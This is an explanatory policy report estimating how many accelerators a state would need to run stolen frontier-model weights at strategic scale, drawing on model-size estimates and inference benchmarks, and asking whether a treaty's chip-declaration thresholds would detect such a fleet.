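# How much inference compute a state would need to exploit a stolen frontier AI model, and whether a treaty could detect it

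## What must a state still supply after stealing a frontier model?

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The best known, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, are closed, meaning their developers sell access over the internet but keep the models on guarded servers. A model consists mostly of its weights, a very large file of numbers. During training, the developer's computers pass enormous quantities of text through the model and gradually adjust the weights until it responds well. After that, the weights stay fixed. Anyone with a copy, suitable software and enough hardware can run the model. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference.

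A state that stole a model's weights would avoid the training but not the inference, as RAND, an American research organisation, pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of chip-years and reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief would avoid these costs, and RAND listed only two things the thief would still need. The first is the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections into which the weights fit. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights and perhaps possible to infer from them. The second is computing power for inference, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

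Half a cent is negligible for a thief with a few questions, but running thousands of copies of an expert-level model continuously would cost much more. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a thief still faces the full cost of running the model.

### Tokens, accelerators and H100-equivalents

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes. Three English words make about four tokens. The model takes in a batch of input tokens, such as a question, a document or computer code, and then writes its output one token at a time.

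The chips that do this work are accelerators, processors specialised for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia makes the H100, Google makes TPUs, and Huawei makes the Ascend line in China. To add up a mixed fleet, analysts usually convert every chip to H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Users* (2026), a database from the research group Epoch AI, does so by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic, by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The world's stock of AI chips passed 15 million H100-equivalents around January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

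H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, but inference often has to wait for data to move between memory and processor, or between chips. To account for this, Li (2026), in *Inference Performance Index*, also compares chips on memory and communication. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts one year's growth in capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks on their own) at 4.6-fold, against 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity. A fleet of recent chips can therefore probably do more inference with a stolen model than its H100-equivalent count suggests.

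### Why a cap on training misses a thief

Designers of AI treaties look for quantities that one state can check in another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one state could verify where another state's AI chips are, whether that state is using known chips for a large training run, and whether the test results it reports for its models are authentic. Chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, so inspectors can count them. The size of a training run is a rough proxy for how dangerous the resulting model might be.

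Lawmakers have used the same proxy. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, or floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would place training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP, a thousandth of the EU's threshold, under international monitoring. It also sets a declaration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, roughly a millionth of the world's stock. States would have to report any group of chips above that size, which the draft calls a covered chip cluster, and open it to monitoring.

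A state that steals a model avoids the training cap because someone else has already trained it, in another country and possibly before the treaty existed. The draft would also prohibit further training of existing models above $10^{23}$ FLOP. That limit would constrain a state that wanted to rework the stolen model heavily, but not one that ran it unchanged.

Heavy use of the model also doesn't count towards a training cap, even when it takes a comparable amount of computation. A model performs about two operations per token for each weight it uses. If it uses 100 billion weights per token, processing 50 trillion tokens takes $10^{25}$ FLOP, the European threshold. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. The comparison is loose because that total includes input, and serving systems avoid repeating some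 of the work on text they have already read. Still, a state with a stolen model could use a frontier-scale amount of computation every few weeks without training anything.

Scher and Thiergart called monitoring inference critical to many policy goals but hard to achieve, because the monitor has to know about all of it. The remedy they found promising was to keep the weights from leaving a closely watched data centre, which is no longer possible once they have been stolen. They also proposed limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, which would hamper training across many groups but deliberately leave room for text inference. The part of such a treaty that remains useful against a thief is therefore the count of chips.

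### Theft and distillation

As of December 2026, no government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the full weights of a frontier model. That is weak evidence that none has, because both the thief and the victim would have reasons to keep quiet. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leak irreversibly released the weights of one of the most capable models of its time. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024, and no one has publicly attributed either leak to a state.

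Most of what the news has called stealing in 2026 is distillation, in which a developer sends many queries to a better model and trains a new model on the answers. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of this, though The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this is a weaker charge than saying the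 government directed it. China has dismissed the American claims, according to the Associated Press's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

Distilling a model and stealing its weights are quite different for a treaty. A distiller still has to train a model, so a cap on training might catch the run. The result is a separate, usually cheaper model that imitates the original, and making it requires long access to a service whose owner can see the queries. A state that steals the weights has the original at full strength and needs no further contact with the developer, who cannot see what the state does with the model. The state also needs all the hardware the original requires, and that hardware is the best remaining clue to what the state is doing.

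### Strategic scale

How much inference compute a state needs depends on the workload. An intelligence analyst might ask one copy of the model 50 questions a day, each with 8,000 tokens of background, and receive 1,000 tokens in reply to each. That is 450,000 tokens a day, which would cost about two dollars at RAND's 2024 price. The analyst may become much better at the job, but this would not change the balance of power between states.

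Suppose a state ran 10,000 agents, each a separate thread of the model's work, around the clock. At 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI uses as the slowest speed users will accept, they would write about 30 billion tokens a day. Agents also read far more than they write. At 25 input tokens for every output token, a ratio Epoch AI uses for moderately long agent tasks, the total is about 790 billion tokens a day, with no deduction for text the system has already processed. At RAND's price of half a cent per thousand tokens, that comes to almost $4 million a day, and a year of it would cost many times what GPT-4 cost to train. The true bill would be lower, because reading is cheaper than writing and prices have fallen since 2024, but it would still be a significant expense.

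Strategic scale means a sustained workload, measured in tokens per day, that is large enough to alter the military, cyber or AI-development balance between states. A state could borrow chips from civilian users for a weekend, but to run a workload for months it would need its own chips or long-term access to someone else's. There is no agreed threshold for strategic scale, and military planning, hacking and AI research would probably each have a different one. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of work, since an agent can use millions of them on an approach that fails.

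Commercial use gives some idea of the magnitudes. All the figures below derive from Epoch AI, apart from the two invented workloads.

| Workload | Output tokens per day | Input and output tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst, 50 questions | 50,000 | 450,000 |
| One Meta employee, on average | about 1 million | about 24 million |
| One Apple engineer at a reported $300 daily limit, at Claude Opus 4.7 prices | about 5 million | not given |
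| 10,000 agents without pause | 30 billion | about 790 billion |
| All of Meta's staff | about 90 billion | about 2 trillion |
| Google, all services | about 11 trillion | about 100 trillion |

The output figures for Meta and Google rest on Epoch AI's guesses about how much input accompanies each output token, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the models that produced those tokens were. Even so, 10,000 agents running continuously would use less than half the tokens that one technology company already uses for its own staff. A workload that might matter a great deal between states is fairly ordinary by industry standards, which will make it harder to detect.

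### From tokens to a fleet

To get from a workload to a number of chips, the estimator begins with memory. All of a model's weights have to sit in the accelerators' memory while it runs, so even the lone analyst needs enough chips to hold one complete copy. After that comes throughput, the number of tokens each accelerator processes per second. One loaded copy can work on many tasks at once, which is why 10,000 agents do not need 10,000 copies. The demand of each use, in tokens per day, then fixes the size of the fleet:

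$$N = \max\left(M,\ \frac{D}{86{,}400 \times r \times u}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of accelerators, $M$ is the number needed to hold one copy of the model, $D$ is the demand in tokens per day, $r$ is the throughput in tokens per second per accelerator, and $u$ is the utilisation, the share of the fleet's capacity that does useful work. There are 86,400 seconds in a day. $D$ and $r$ must count the same tokens, either output only or both input and output.

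The number of accelerators needed for the analyst depends almost entirely on $M$, while the number needed for the 10,000 agents depends mainly on demand, throughput and utilisation. With an invented throughput of 500 output tokens per second and a utilisation of one half, the agents would need 1,400 accelerators. If the estimates of demand, throughput and utilisation were each wrong by a factor of two, all pushing the estimate the same way, the fleet estimate would be wrong by a factor of eight. After conversion to H100-equivalents, the result can be compared with a treaty's declaration threshold. If the fleet is above the threshold and the state does not declare it, detection depends on whether its buildings, electricity use or chip purchases would reveal it.

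All of this assumes that the theft succeeded and that the thief has software that can serve the model tolerably well. The second assumption is more generous. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weights, which are a discrete digital object, from the know-how of the people who build AI systems, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and memories. A thief can learn some of that know-how from the weights, but probably not everything a developer has learned about running the model efficiently. A thief with less efficient software needs more chips for the same work, so estimates based on throughput figures from well-tuned commercial systems will tend to understate how many chips the thief needs.

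Developers of closed models keep the models' size and design secret, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it knows little about either. Its calculations use Kimi K2.6 as a stand-in. This model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI has about a trillion weights and is open-weight, meaning that Moonshot has published the weights for anyone to run. In May 2026 it was the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index. A closed frontier model could be several times larger and would need proportionally more memory.

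## How many accelerators does one running copy need?

The smallest number of accelerators that can run a model, $M$ in the formula above, depends on memory. An accelerator works on numbers in its own fast memory, and an H100 has 80 GB of it. The weights of a frontier model take up far more than that, so whoever runs the model spreads them over several chips, which pass intermediate results to one another. Together the chips must hold the weights and the key-value cache, the model's working memory for the tasks in progress:

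$$M = \left\lceil \frac{P \times b + K}{m} \right\rceil$$

Here $P$ is the total number of parameters (the individual weights), $b$ is the number of bytes per parameter, $K$ is the size of the key-value cache and $m$ is the memory per chip. The brackets mean to round up to a whole chip. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to its developer's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At half a byte each, they take 800 GB. That fills ten H100s exactly and leaves no room for a cache, so the model would need an eleventh to run.

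### Total and active parameters

V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 49 billion of its parameters, about 3 percent, for any one token. Most of the weights in such a model belong to "experts", which are small networks within each layer. For each token, a component called the router picks a few experts in each layer to use. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which Nvidia describes as a fine-grained mixture of experts, has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them per token.

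This design saves arithmetic but not memory. The router selects experts separately for each token, so the next token may need an expert that the last one skipped. With hundreds of tasks running at once, almost every expert is used at each step. An operator could keep some experts in a server's ordinary memory and fetch them when needed, but this is much slower than reading them from the accelerator's own memory. For a fleet with a heavy workload, it is reasonable to assume that all the parameters stay on the accelerators.

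### Quantisation

Quantisation means rounding a model's weights so that they fit into fewer bits. A weight takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so quantisation software usually divides the weights into small groups and stores a scaling factor for each. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used a 4-bit version of Moonshot's Kimi K2, with groups of 128 weights, to fit the model into the available memory. In that version, only the experts that the router chooses between are in 4 bits, while the attention layers and a few other parts stay at 16. Each 1 percent of the weights that stays at 16 bits adds about 3 percent to the size of a 4-bit model, so real 4-bit models take up somewhat more than half a byte per parameter.

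Rounding can make a model worse, but developers have found ways to limit the damage. DeepSeek used quantisation-aware training, which rounds the expert weights late in training so that the model adapts to the rounding. V4 Pro has 4-bit experts, and DeepSeek judges it to be only three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72* lists 66 benchmarked configurations of the model, all at 4 bits.

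Reducing the model's precision might be harder for a thief. If the developer trained the model to run at 8 bits, the thief would have to round the weights further without the benefit of that training, or do more training first. The loss may be small in ordinary use. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites research in which statistical tests on a model's text often failed to detect quantisation. That is weaker evidence for agents, because a slightly higher error rate could add up over thousands of steps. Nvidia's first results for Qwen3.8-Max were at 8 bits, with a 4-bit version still to come. Four bits is therefore a reasonable guess for a thief short of chips, and eight bits for one who wants to be sure of keeping the original's quality.

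### The key-value cache

As a model reads and writes, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in each layer. To write the next token, it compares the current position with the stored keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant, then uses their values. Keeping the keys and values in a cache means the model doesn't have to process the whole text again at every step. But the cache grows with the length of the text, and each task needs a separate one.

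In a conventional design, the cache takes $2 \times L \times h \times d \times b$ bytes per token, where $L$ is the number of layers, $h$ the number of key-value pairs in each layer, $d$ the length of each list and $b$ the bytes used to store each number. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, has 126 layers with eight pairs each and lists of 128 numbers. At one byte per number, that comes to about 258,000 bytes per token. A task with 100,000 tokens of context, or roughly 75,000 words, would need 26 GB, about a third of an H100's memory.

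Newer models need much less. V4 Pro combines the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, and at a million tokens its cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor's. By a rough calculation, that is 5,000 bytes per token, or half a gigabyte for the 100,000-token task. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller model with an even more compact cache, which came close to V4 Pro or beat it on several tests of reasoning and coding. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, its base version scored 45.2, while V4 Pro's scored 51.5. The smaller number of active parameters could explain some of that gap, but heavy compression of the cache may also have lowered the score.

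Nobody outside the companies knows how large the caches of closed models are. Epoch AI measured response times and found that they rise much more gently with input length for Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's, which suggests that the two companies handle long texts differently. A stolen model's cache could plausibly be as small as V4 Pro's or as large as Llama's, which is about fifty times bigger.

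### How large are the closed models?

Chinese developers publish the sizes of their open models. The largest as of August 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is building a trillion-parameter open model*. xAI has disclosed more than most American developers of closed models. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in November 2025 that Grok 5 has 6 trillion parameters and that Grok 3 and Grok 4 are based on a 3-trillion-parameter model, according to the newsletter *The Memo* (2026). The specifications in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include the price and maximum input length, but not the number of parameters.

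Outsiders have tried to work out the sizes from what the models know. A model can get better at reasoning without getting larger, but no amount of reasoning will produce the founding year of an obscure museum, so the model has to store it somewhere. Earlier research that Li cites puts the capacity of a model at two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and tested them on open-weight models of known size, 93 of which went into the final fit. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in total parameters. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li ran this relationship in reverse:

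$$\hat{N} = 10^{(A - \beta)/\alpha}$$

Here $\hat{N}$ is the estimated size in billions of parameters, $A$ is the share of questions the model answers correctly, $\alpha$ is the slope of 0.159 and $\beta$ is the intercept of the fitted line. An error of one percentage point in the score changes the size estimate by about 16 percent, and an error of seven and a half points can triple it.

The first version of Li's paper estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion, and both figures circulated widely. Benjamin and Lawrence then reran Li's code and found two serious problems. Li's scoring at the time deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could score below zero on a tier. Li wrote that these negative scores counted in full, but the code raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more, and flattened the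 fitted line relating score to size. On a flatter line, a closed model's lead in score over the open models implies a much larger difference in size. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else.

Correcting both problems gave estimates of about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and about 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. Benjamin and Lawrence did not believe these numbers either, and took them as evidence that the estimates depend too much on choices about method. They still thought the basic idea was sound, and they confirmed that factual recall rises steadily with model size.

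Li accepted the criticism, stopped deducting points for wrong answers and removed 89 faulty questions. The revised paper puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.6 trillion and the more recent Claude Fable 5 at 3.5 trillion. Its 90 percent intervals run from about a third of each estimate to three times it. Li warns that the uncertainty is even greater above a trillion parameters, because there are hardly any open models of that size to calibrate against. Musk's figures allow a partial check. The revised method gives 2.1 trillion for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4, a third below Musk's figures, which are still well within the intervals.

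The method can underestimate the size of models that often refuse to answer, because it counts a refusal the same as not knowing. It estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 has 236 billion parameters, a small fraction of its estimate for Opus 4.6. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds.

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimated lower bounds on model size by testing how well models could supply the next word in 37 famous texts, including *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible, and comparing them with open models of known size. By this method, Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters and GPT-5.3 at least 217 billion. The bounds held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models he checked, but they ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true size, so a model could be much larger than its bound.

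Speed and price also give clues to a model's size, because a larger model has to read more weights from memory for each token, which makes it slower and more expensive to serve. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, noted that OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than 55 and cost $30. He used a model of serving costs to estimate that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4, and warned that he could easily be off by a factor of two. He also expected the next generation of models to be larger again.

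This approach is harder to use now that mixture-of-experts models are common, because speed depends mainly on active parameters, while memory depends mainly on total parameters. Prices are not much help either. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found no simple relationship between the prices of large models and their total parameter counts. Many sellers seem to set their prices close to the developer's own.

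Other estimates of model size start from the hardware. Chips in the same rack exchange data much faster than chips in different racks, so a developer has good reason to build a model that fits in one rack with room left for the cache. Nvidia's GB300 rack has 72 chips with 288 GB each, or about 21,000 GB in total. If the weights take up half of that at 8 bits per parameter, the model can have about 10 trillion parameters. Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra system has about 6,000 GB, enough for 3 trillion on the same assumptions. Online commenters who reason this way have guessed 3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.8 and 10 trillion for Anthropic's Mythos 5. But a rack's memory only indicates what a developer could run efficiently. The developer might prefer a smaller, cheaper model, or use 4 bits per parameter and fit twice as many.

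| Model | Total parameters, in trillions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 | published |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 | published |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 3 | Musk's statement |
| Grok 5 | 6 | Musk's statement |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | at least 0.4 | memory of famous texts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 (0.5 to 5.1) | obscure facts, revised version |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 5 | newsletter's guess from prices and hardware |
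| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 (1.1 to 11.2) | obscure facts, revised version |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5 | obscure facts, critics' correction |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 (1.5 to 15.1) | obscure facts, revised version |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | obscure facts, first version |

None of these estimates covers the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in late 2026. Most of those models probably have between 1.6 and 10 trillion parameters. About 5 trillion is a reasonable middle case, but a model larger than 10 trillion would not be very surprising.

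### The minimum footprint

The table below gives the number of chips needed to hold the weights alone, with no memory set aside for the cache. The 80 GB chip is an H100. The 288 GB chip is the one in a GB300 rack, and each counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

| Parameters | Bits per weight | Weights | 80 GB chips | 288 GB chips | 288 GB chips, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 trillion | 4 | 800 GB | 10 | 3 | 8 |
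| 1.6 trillion | 8 | 1,600 GB | 20 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 trillion | 4 | 2,500 GB | 32 | 9 | 23 |
| 5 trillion | 8 | 5,000 GB | 63 | 18 | 45 |
| 10 trillion | 4 | 5,000 GB | 63 | 18 | 45 |
| 10 trillion | 8 | 10,000 GB | 125 | 35 | 88 |

Memory has grown more than computing speed in newer chips, so the same model needs fewer H100-equivalents on them. The number of chips will often be higher in practice because H100s usually come in servers of eight. The smallest model in the table would occupy two servers, or 16 chips with 1,280 GB of memory in total, which is right at the draft treaty's declaration threshold.

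A copy running on the minimum number of chips can't do much at once. At 4 bits, a 5-trillion-parameter model on 32 H100s has only 60 GB left for its cache. That is enough for two tasks of 100,000 tokens each with a cache like Llama's, or about 120 with one like V4 Pro's. Roughly doubling the number of chips to 63 increases the cache space to more than 2,500 GB, enough for about 100 tasks with the Llama-like cache or 5,000 with the other. The extra chips also share the computation, so nobody with a large workload would stop at the minimum. Nvidia's statement that Qwen3.8-Max requires data-centre-scale hardware makes sense only for such workloads, because at 8 bits that model's weights would fit on nine of the 288 GB chips.

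The dispute over model size therefore matters most for small users. An intelligence service with only a few dozen analysts would find it much easier to run a single copy on 10 chips than on 125. For a fleet like the 1,400 accelerators in the earlier example, model size matters mainly because it affects how many tokens each chip can process.

### What the weights file leaves out

A thief could infer much of the architecture from the weights file, which normally lists arrays of numbers with their dimensions and often their names. The file may omit other details, such as the mathematical functions the model applies between the arrays. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one commenter guessed that rebuilding the missing details could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how much of the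 design was new. The same commenter thought the question was somewhat unrealistic, because anyone who could steal the weights could probably also steal important parts of the code.

The thief would also need serving software to divide the model among the chips, group tasks together and manage their caches. Free programs such as vLLM and SGLang do this for large open models, including Qwen3.8-Max, and engineers could probably adapt them to a closed model with a similar design. The engineers would still lack optimisations like those DeepSeek wrote for V4, which include code that lets chips exchange data while they calculate and a system that keeps reusable parts of the cache on disk. Without these, throughput would be lower, but the minimum number of chips would hardly change.

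## How much work does each accelerator do?

Published throughput figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, range from about a hundred to nearly a hundred thousand tokens per second per chip. Using them in the fleet formula would give fleet sizes that differ by a factor of almost a thousand. Most of the gap comes from the kind of work the chip is doing and which tokens the benchmark counts, so an estimator has to settle both before using any of the figures.

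### Reading and writing

A model handles a request in two phases. During prefill it reads the input. All the input tokens are available at the start, so the accelerator can process thousands of them together, and prefill speed depends mainly on how fast it can calculate. During decode the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The accelerator must fetch the model's weights from memory again for every token. If it is working on only one task, fetching the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic.

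Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts this into a formula. For a model that fits on one chip and uses all its parameters for every token, the time to write the next token is

$$t = \max\left(\frac{P \times b}{W},\ \frac{2 \times P \times n}{C}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, $b$ the bytes per parameter, $W$ the memory bandwidth (how many bytes the chip can read per second), $n$ the number of tasks the chip works on together and $C$ the number of operations it can do per second. The left-hand term is the time to read the weights, and the right-hand term is the time to do the arithmetic. The chip can do both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

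An H100 reads about 3,350 GB per second from memory and does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If it runs a model with 50 billion parameters at one byte each, reading the weights for each token takes 15 milliseconds, so a single task gets 67 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.05 milliseconds, and the processors sit idle the rest of the time.

### Many tasks at once

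Batching means writing the next token for many tasks in the same pass through the model. The chip reads the weights once and uses them for every task. With 300 tasks, the pass in the example still takes 15 milliseconds but produces 300 tokens, so the chip writes 20,000 tokens per second. At that point, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, and adding more tasks would slow all of them down without raising the chip's total output.

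Real chips fall well short of 20,000, but batching has a measurable benefit. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests by Zhuang and colleagues on Nvidia's A800, in which the cost per token fell by a factor of 2.6 as simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48.

Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches. One task uses only a few experts, but each additional task needs others, so at first the number of experts read grows with the batch. Erdil gives the expected share of experts read for $n$ tasks as $1 - (1 - 1/s)^n$, where $s$ is the total number of experts divided by the number used per token. If $s$ is 50, one task reads 2 percent of the experts, 50 tasks read 64 percent and 200 tasks read 98 percent. Further tasks add almost no reading only once the batch is about that large.

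V4 Pro holds about 33 parameters in memory for each one it uses on a given token. By the same reasoning as before, it would take about 33 times as many tasks to keep the processors busy, or roughly 10,000 on a group of H100s at 8 bits. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes tests with even more, up to 21,504 tasks at once on Nvidia's GB300 racks. A state with a few hundred tasks would get much less work out of each chip than a state with tens of thousands, so the number of chips needed grows more slowly than the workload.

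Batching doesn't help with the key-value cache, because each task has its own. At 100,000 tokens of context, a Llama-like cache takes up 26 GB, which an H100 can read about 130 times per second. Each new token requires one read, so the H100 can write at most about 130 tokens per second on such tasks, however large the batch. V4 Pro has a much smaller cache and reads only selected parts of it, so its limit is at least fifty times higher. For long agent tasks, the design of a stolen model's cache could matter more than the number of parameters.

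### Speed against total output

An operator can make each task faster by using smaller batches, or by spreading the model over more chips so that each chip has fewer weights to read. Both waste capacity, because small batches leave the processors idle and chips that share a model spend more time passing results between them. In a simple version of Erdil's model that ignores limits on network bandwidth, running at the highest possible speed costs only about three times as much per token as the arithmetic alone. Erdil considers this unrealistic and expects a much wider range of costs in practice.

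The measurements agree. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports the best results for one Blackwell chip doing coding-agent work at different speeds. The totals below include cached input.

| Tokens per second for each task | Total tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|
| 30 | 87,616 |
| 50 | 71,955 |
| 75 | 11,247 |
| 100 | 8,337 |
| 150 | 7,588 |
| 200 | 4,418 |

Going from 50 to 75 tokens per second cuts the total by more than four-fifths. The drop is probably steeper than it has to be, because the best results at the two speeds come from different serving programs, and engineers may not have tuned the faster settings as well. Even so, a state that can wait for its answers, for example by running agents overnight, needs far fewer chips than one that wants them immediately.

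### What InferenceX counts

The B300 figures come from InferenceX, a public benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The benchmark tests each combination of chip, model and serving software on two kinds of workload.

The simpler kind sends independent requests of fixed length. With 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the B200, another Blackwell chip, reached 2,742 tokens per second on V4 Pro at 75 tokens per second per task, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*. That total includes input tokens, and only a ninth of it, about 300 tokens per second, is output. Lambda, a cloud company, ran a smaller test with 32 parallel requests on a server with eight B200s. It got 4,561 tokens per second in total, of which 912 were output, or 114 output tokens per second per chip.

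The other workload, AgentX, replays recordings of 393 real sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On each turn, the agent sends the model the whole conversation so far, along with the result of its last action, and the model writes a short reply that is often just a call to the next tool. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* gives medians of 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens per request. SemiAnalysis replaces the original text with artificial text of the same length and keeps the pauses during which the agent waited for its tools.

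The server keeps the cache from earlier turns, so it only needs to process new input. The team behind the serving program vLLM (2026) reports that more than 96 percent of the input in AgentX can come from the cache. The headline total still counts this cached input on every turn. A 100,000-token conversation that continues for ten more turns adds more than a million tokens to the total, although the chips process the first 100,000 only once.

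vLLM's own cost comparison makes it possible to estimate how many of the tokens in these totals were output. In its test, 12 GB300 chips ran V4 Pro for 256 agents. Each chip handled 83,000 tokens per second, so together they handled 3.6 billion in an hour. vLLM calculated that the same tokens would cost $2,926 at the prices of Claude Opus 5, which are $0.50 per million tokens of cached input, $5 for new input and $25 for output. If all 3.6 billion tokens had been cached input, the bill would have been $1,793. The higher prices of new input and output account for the other $1,133. That difference implies about 20 million output tokens, or 460 per second per chip, if 4 percent of the input was new, and 46 million, or 1,070 per second per chip, if hardly any was.

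Output was therefore only about 0.6 to 1.3 percent of the total. Of the 83,000 tokens per second, the chip was writing somewhere between 460 and 1,070. The same percentages give a rough conversion for other AgentX results on V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs H200* lists 43,743 tokens per second for the B200, which would convert to 240 to 560 output tokens per second.

### What MLPerf counts

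MLPerf is an older industry benchmark in which companies submit results under common rules. For language models it counts only generated tokens, so cached input doesn't inflate its figures. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists version 6.1 results for DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. A system of 288 GB300 chips produced 2,705,130 tokens per second, or about 9,390 per chip. The B200 produced 7,360 per chip, and Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, produced 16,435 per chip in a preview.

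Those results are for the offline test, which sets no minimum speed for each task. The interactive test allows at most 15 milliseconds per token for each task (about 67 tokens per second), and the GB300's throughput drops to 3,610 tokens per second.

Both MLPerf figures are several times higher than the output rates from InferenceX. R1 has fewer active parameters than V4 Pro, but that explains only a small part of the difference. MLPerf's questions are mostly mathematics, science and programming problems with short prompts and long answers, so the chips spend nearly all their time generating output, and the caches stay small. An agent that reads files, web pages or intelligence reports uses much more chip time per output token. MLPerf is therefore a good guide to the throughput of a stolen model that reasons at length about short questions, but not to that of an agent.

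| Chip | Model | Workload | Tokens per second per task | Published figure per chip | Output tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | V4 Pro | 1,000 in, 1,000 out | 26 | 311 | about 160 |
| B200 | V4 Pro | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 75 | 2,742 | about 300 |
| B200 | V4 Pro | AgentX | 91 | 43,743 | 240 to 560 |
| GB300 | V4 Pro | AgentX | 58 | 83,000 | 460 to 1,070 |
| GB300 | Kimi K3 | AgentX | 63 | 11,800 | 50 to 140 |
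| GB300 | DeepSeek-R1 | MLPerf interactive | at least 67 | 3,610 | 3,610 |
| GB300 | DeepSeek-R1 | MLPerf offline | no minimum | 9,390 | 9,390 |

Engineers are still improving these results. By November 2026 the GB300 could deliver nearly the same total on AgentX at 103 tokens per second per task, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200*.

### Hopper chips

A state under export controls may have to rely on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and the H200. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it should do somewhat better. With 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, the H200 handled 311 to 370 tokens per second on V4 Pro, about half of them output, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — H200 vs MI300X*.

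Hopper does much worse with agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) found that the H200 could serve V4 Pro to a few agents at a competitive cost. With many agents, it had too little memory for their caches and had to keep caches in the server's ordinary memory, which made the delays unreasonable.

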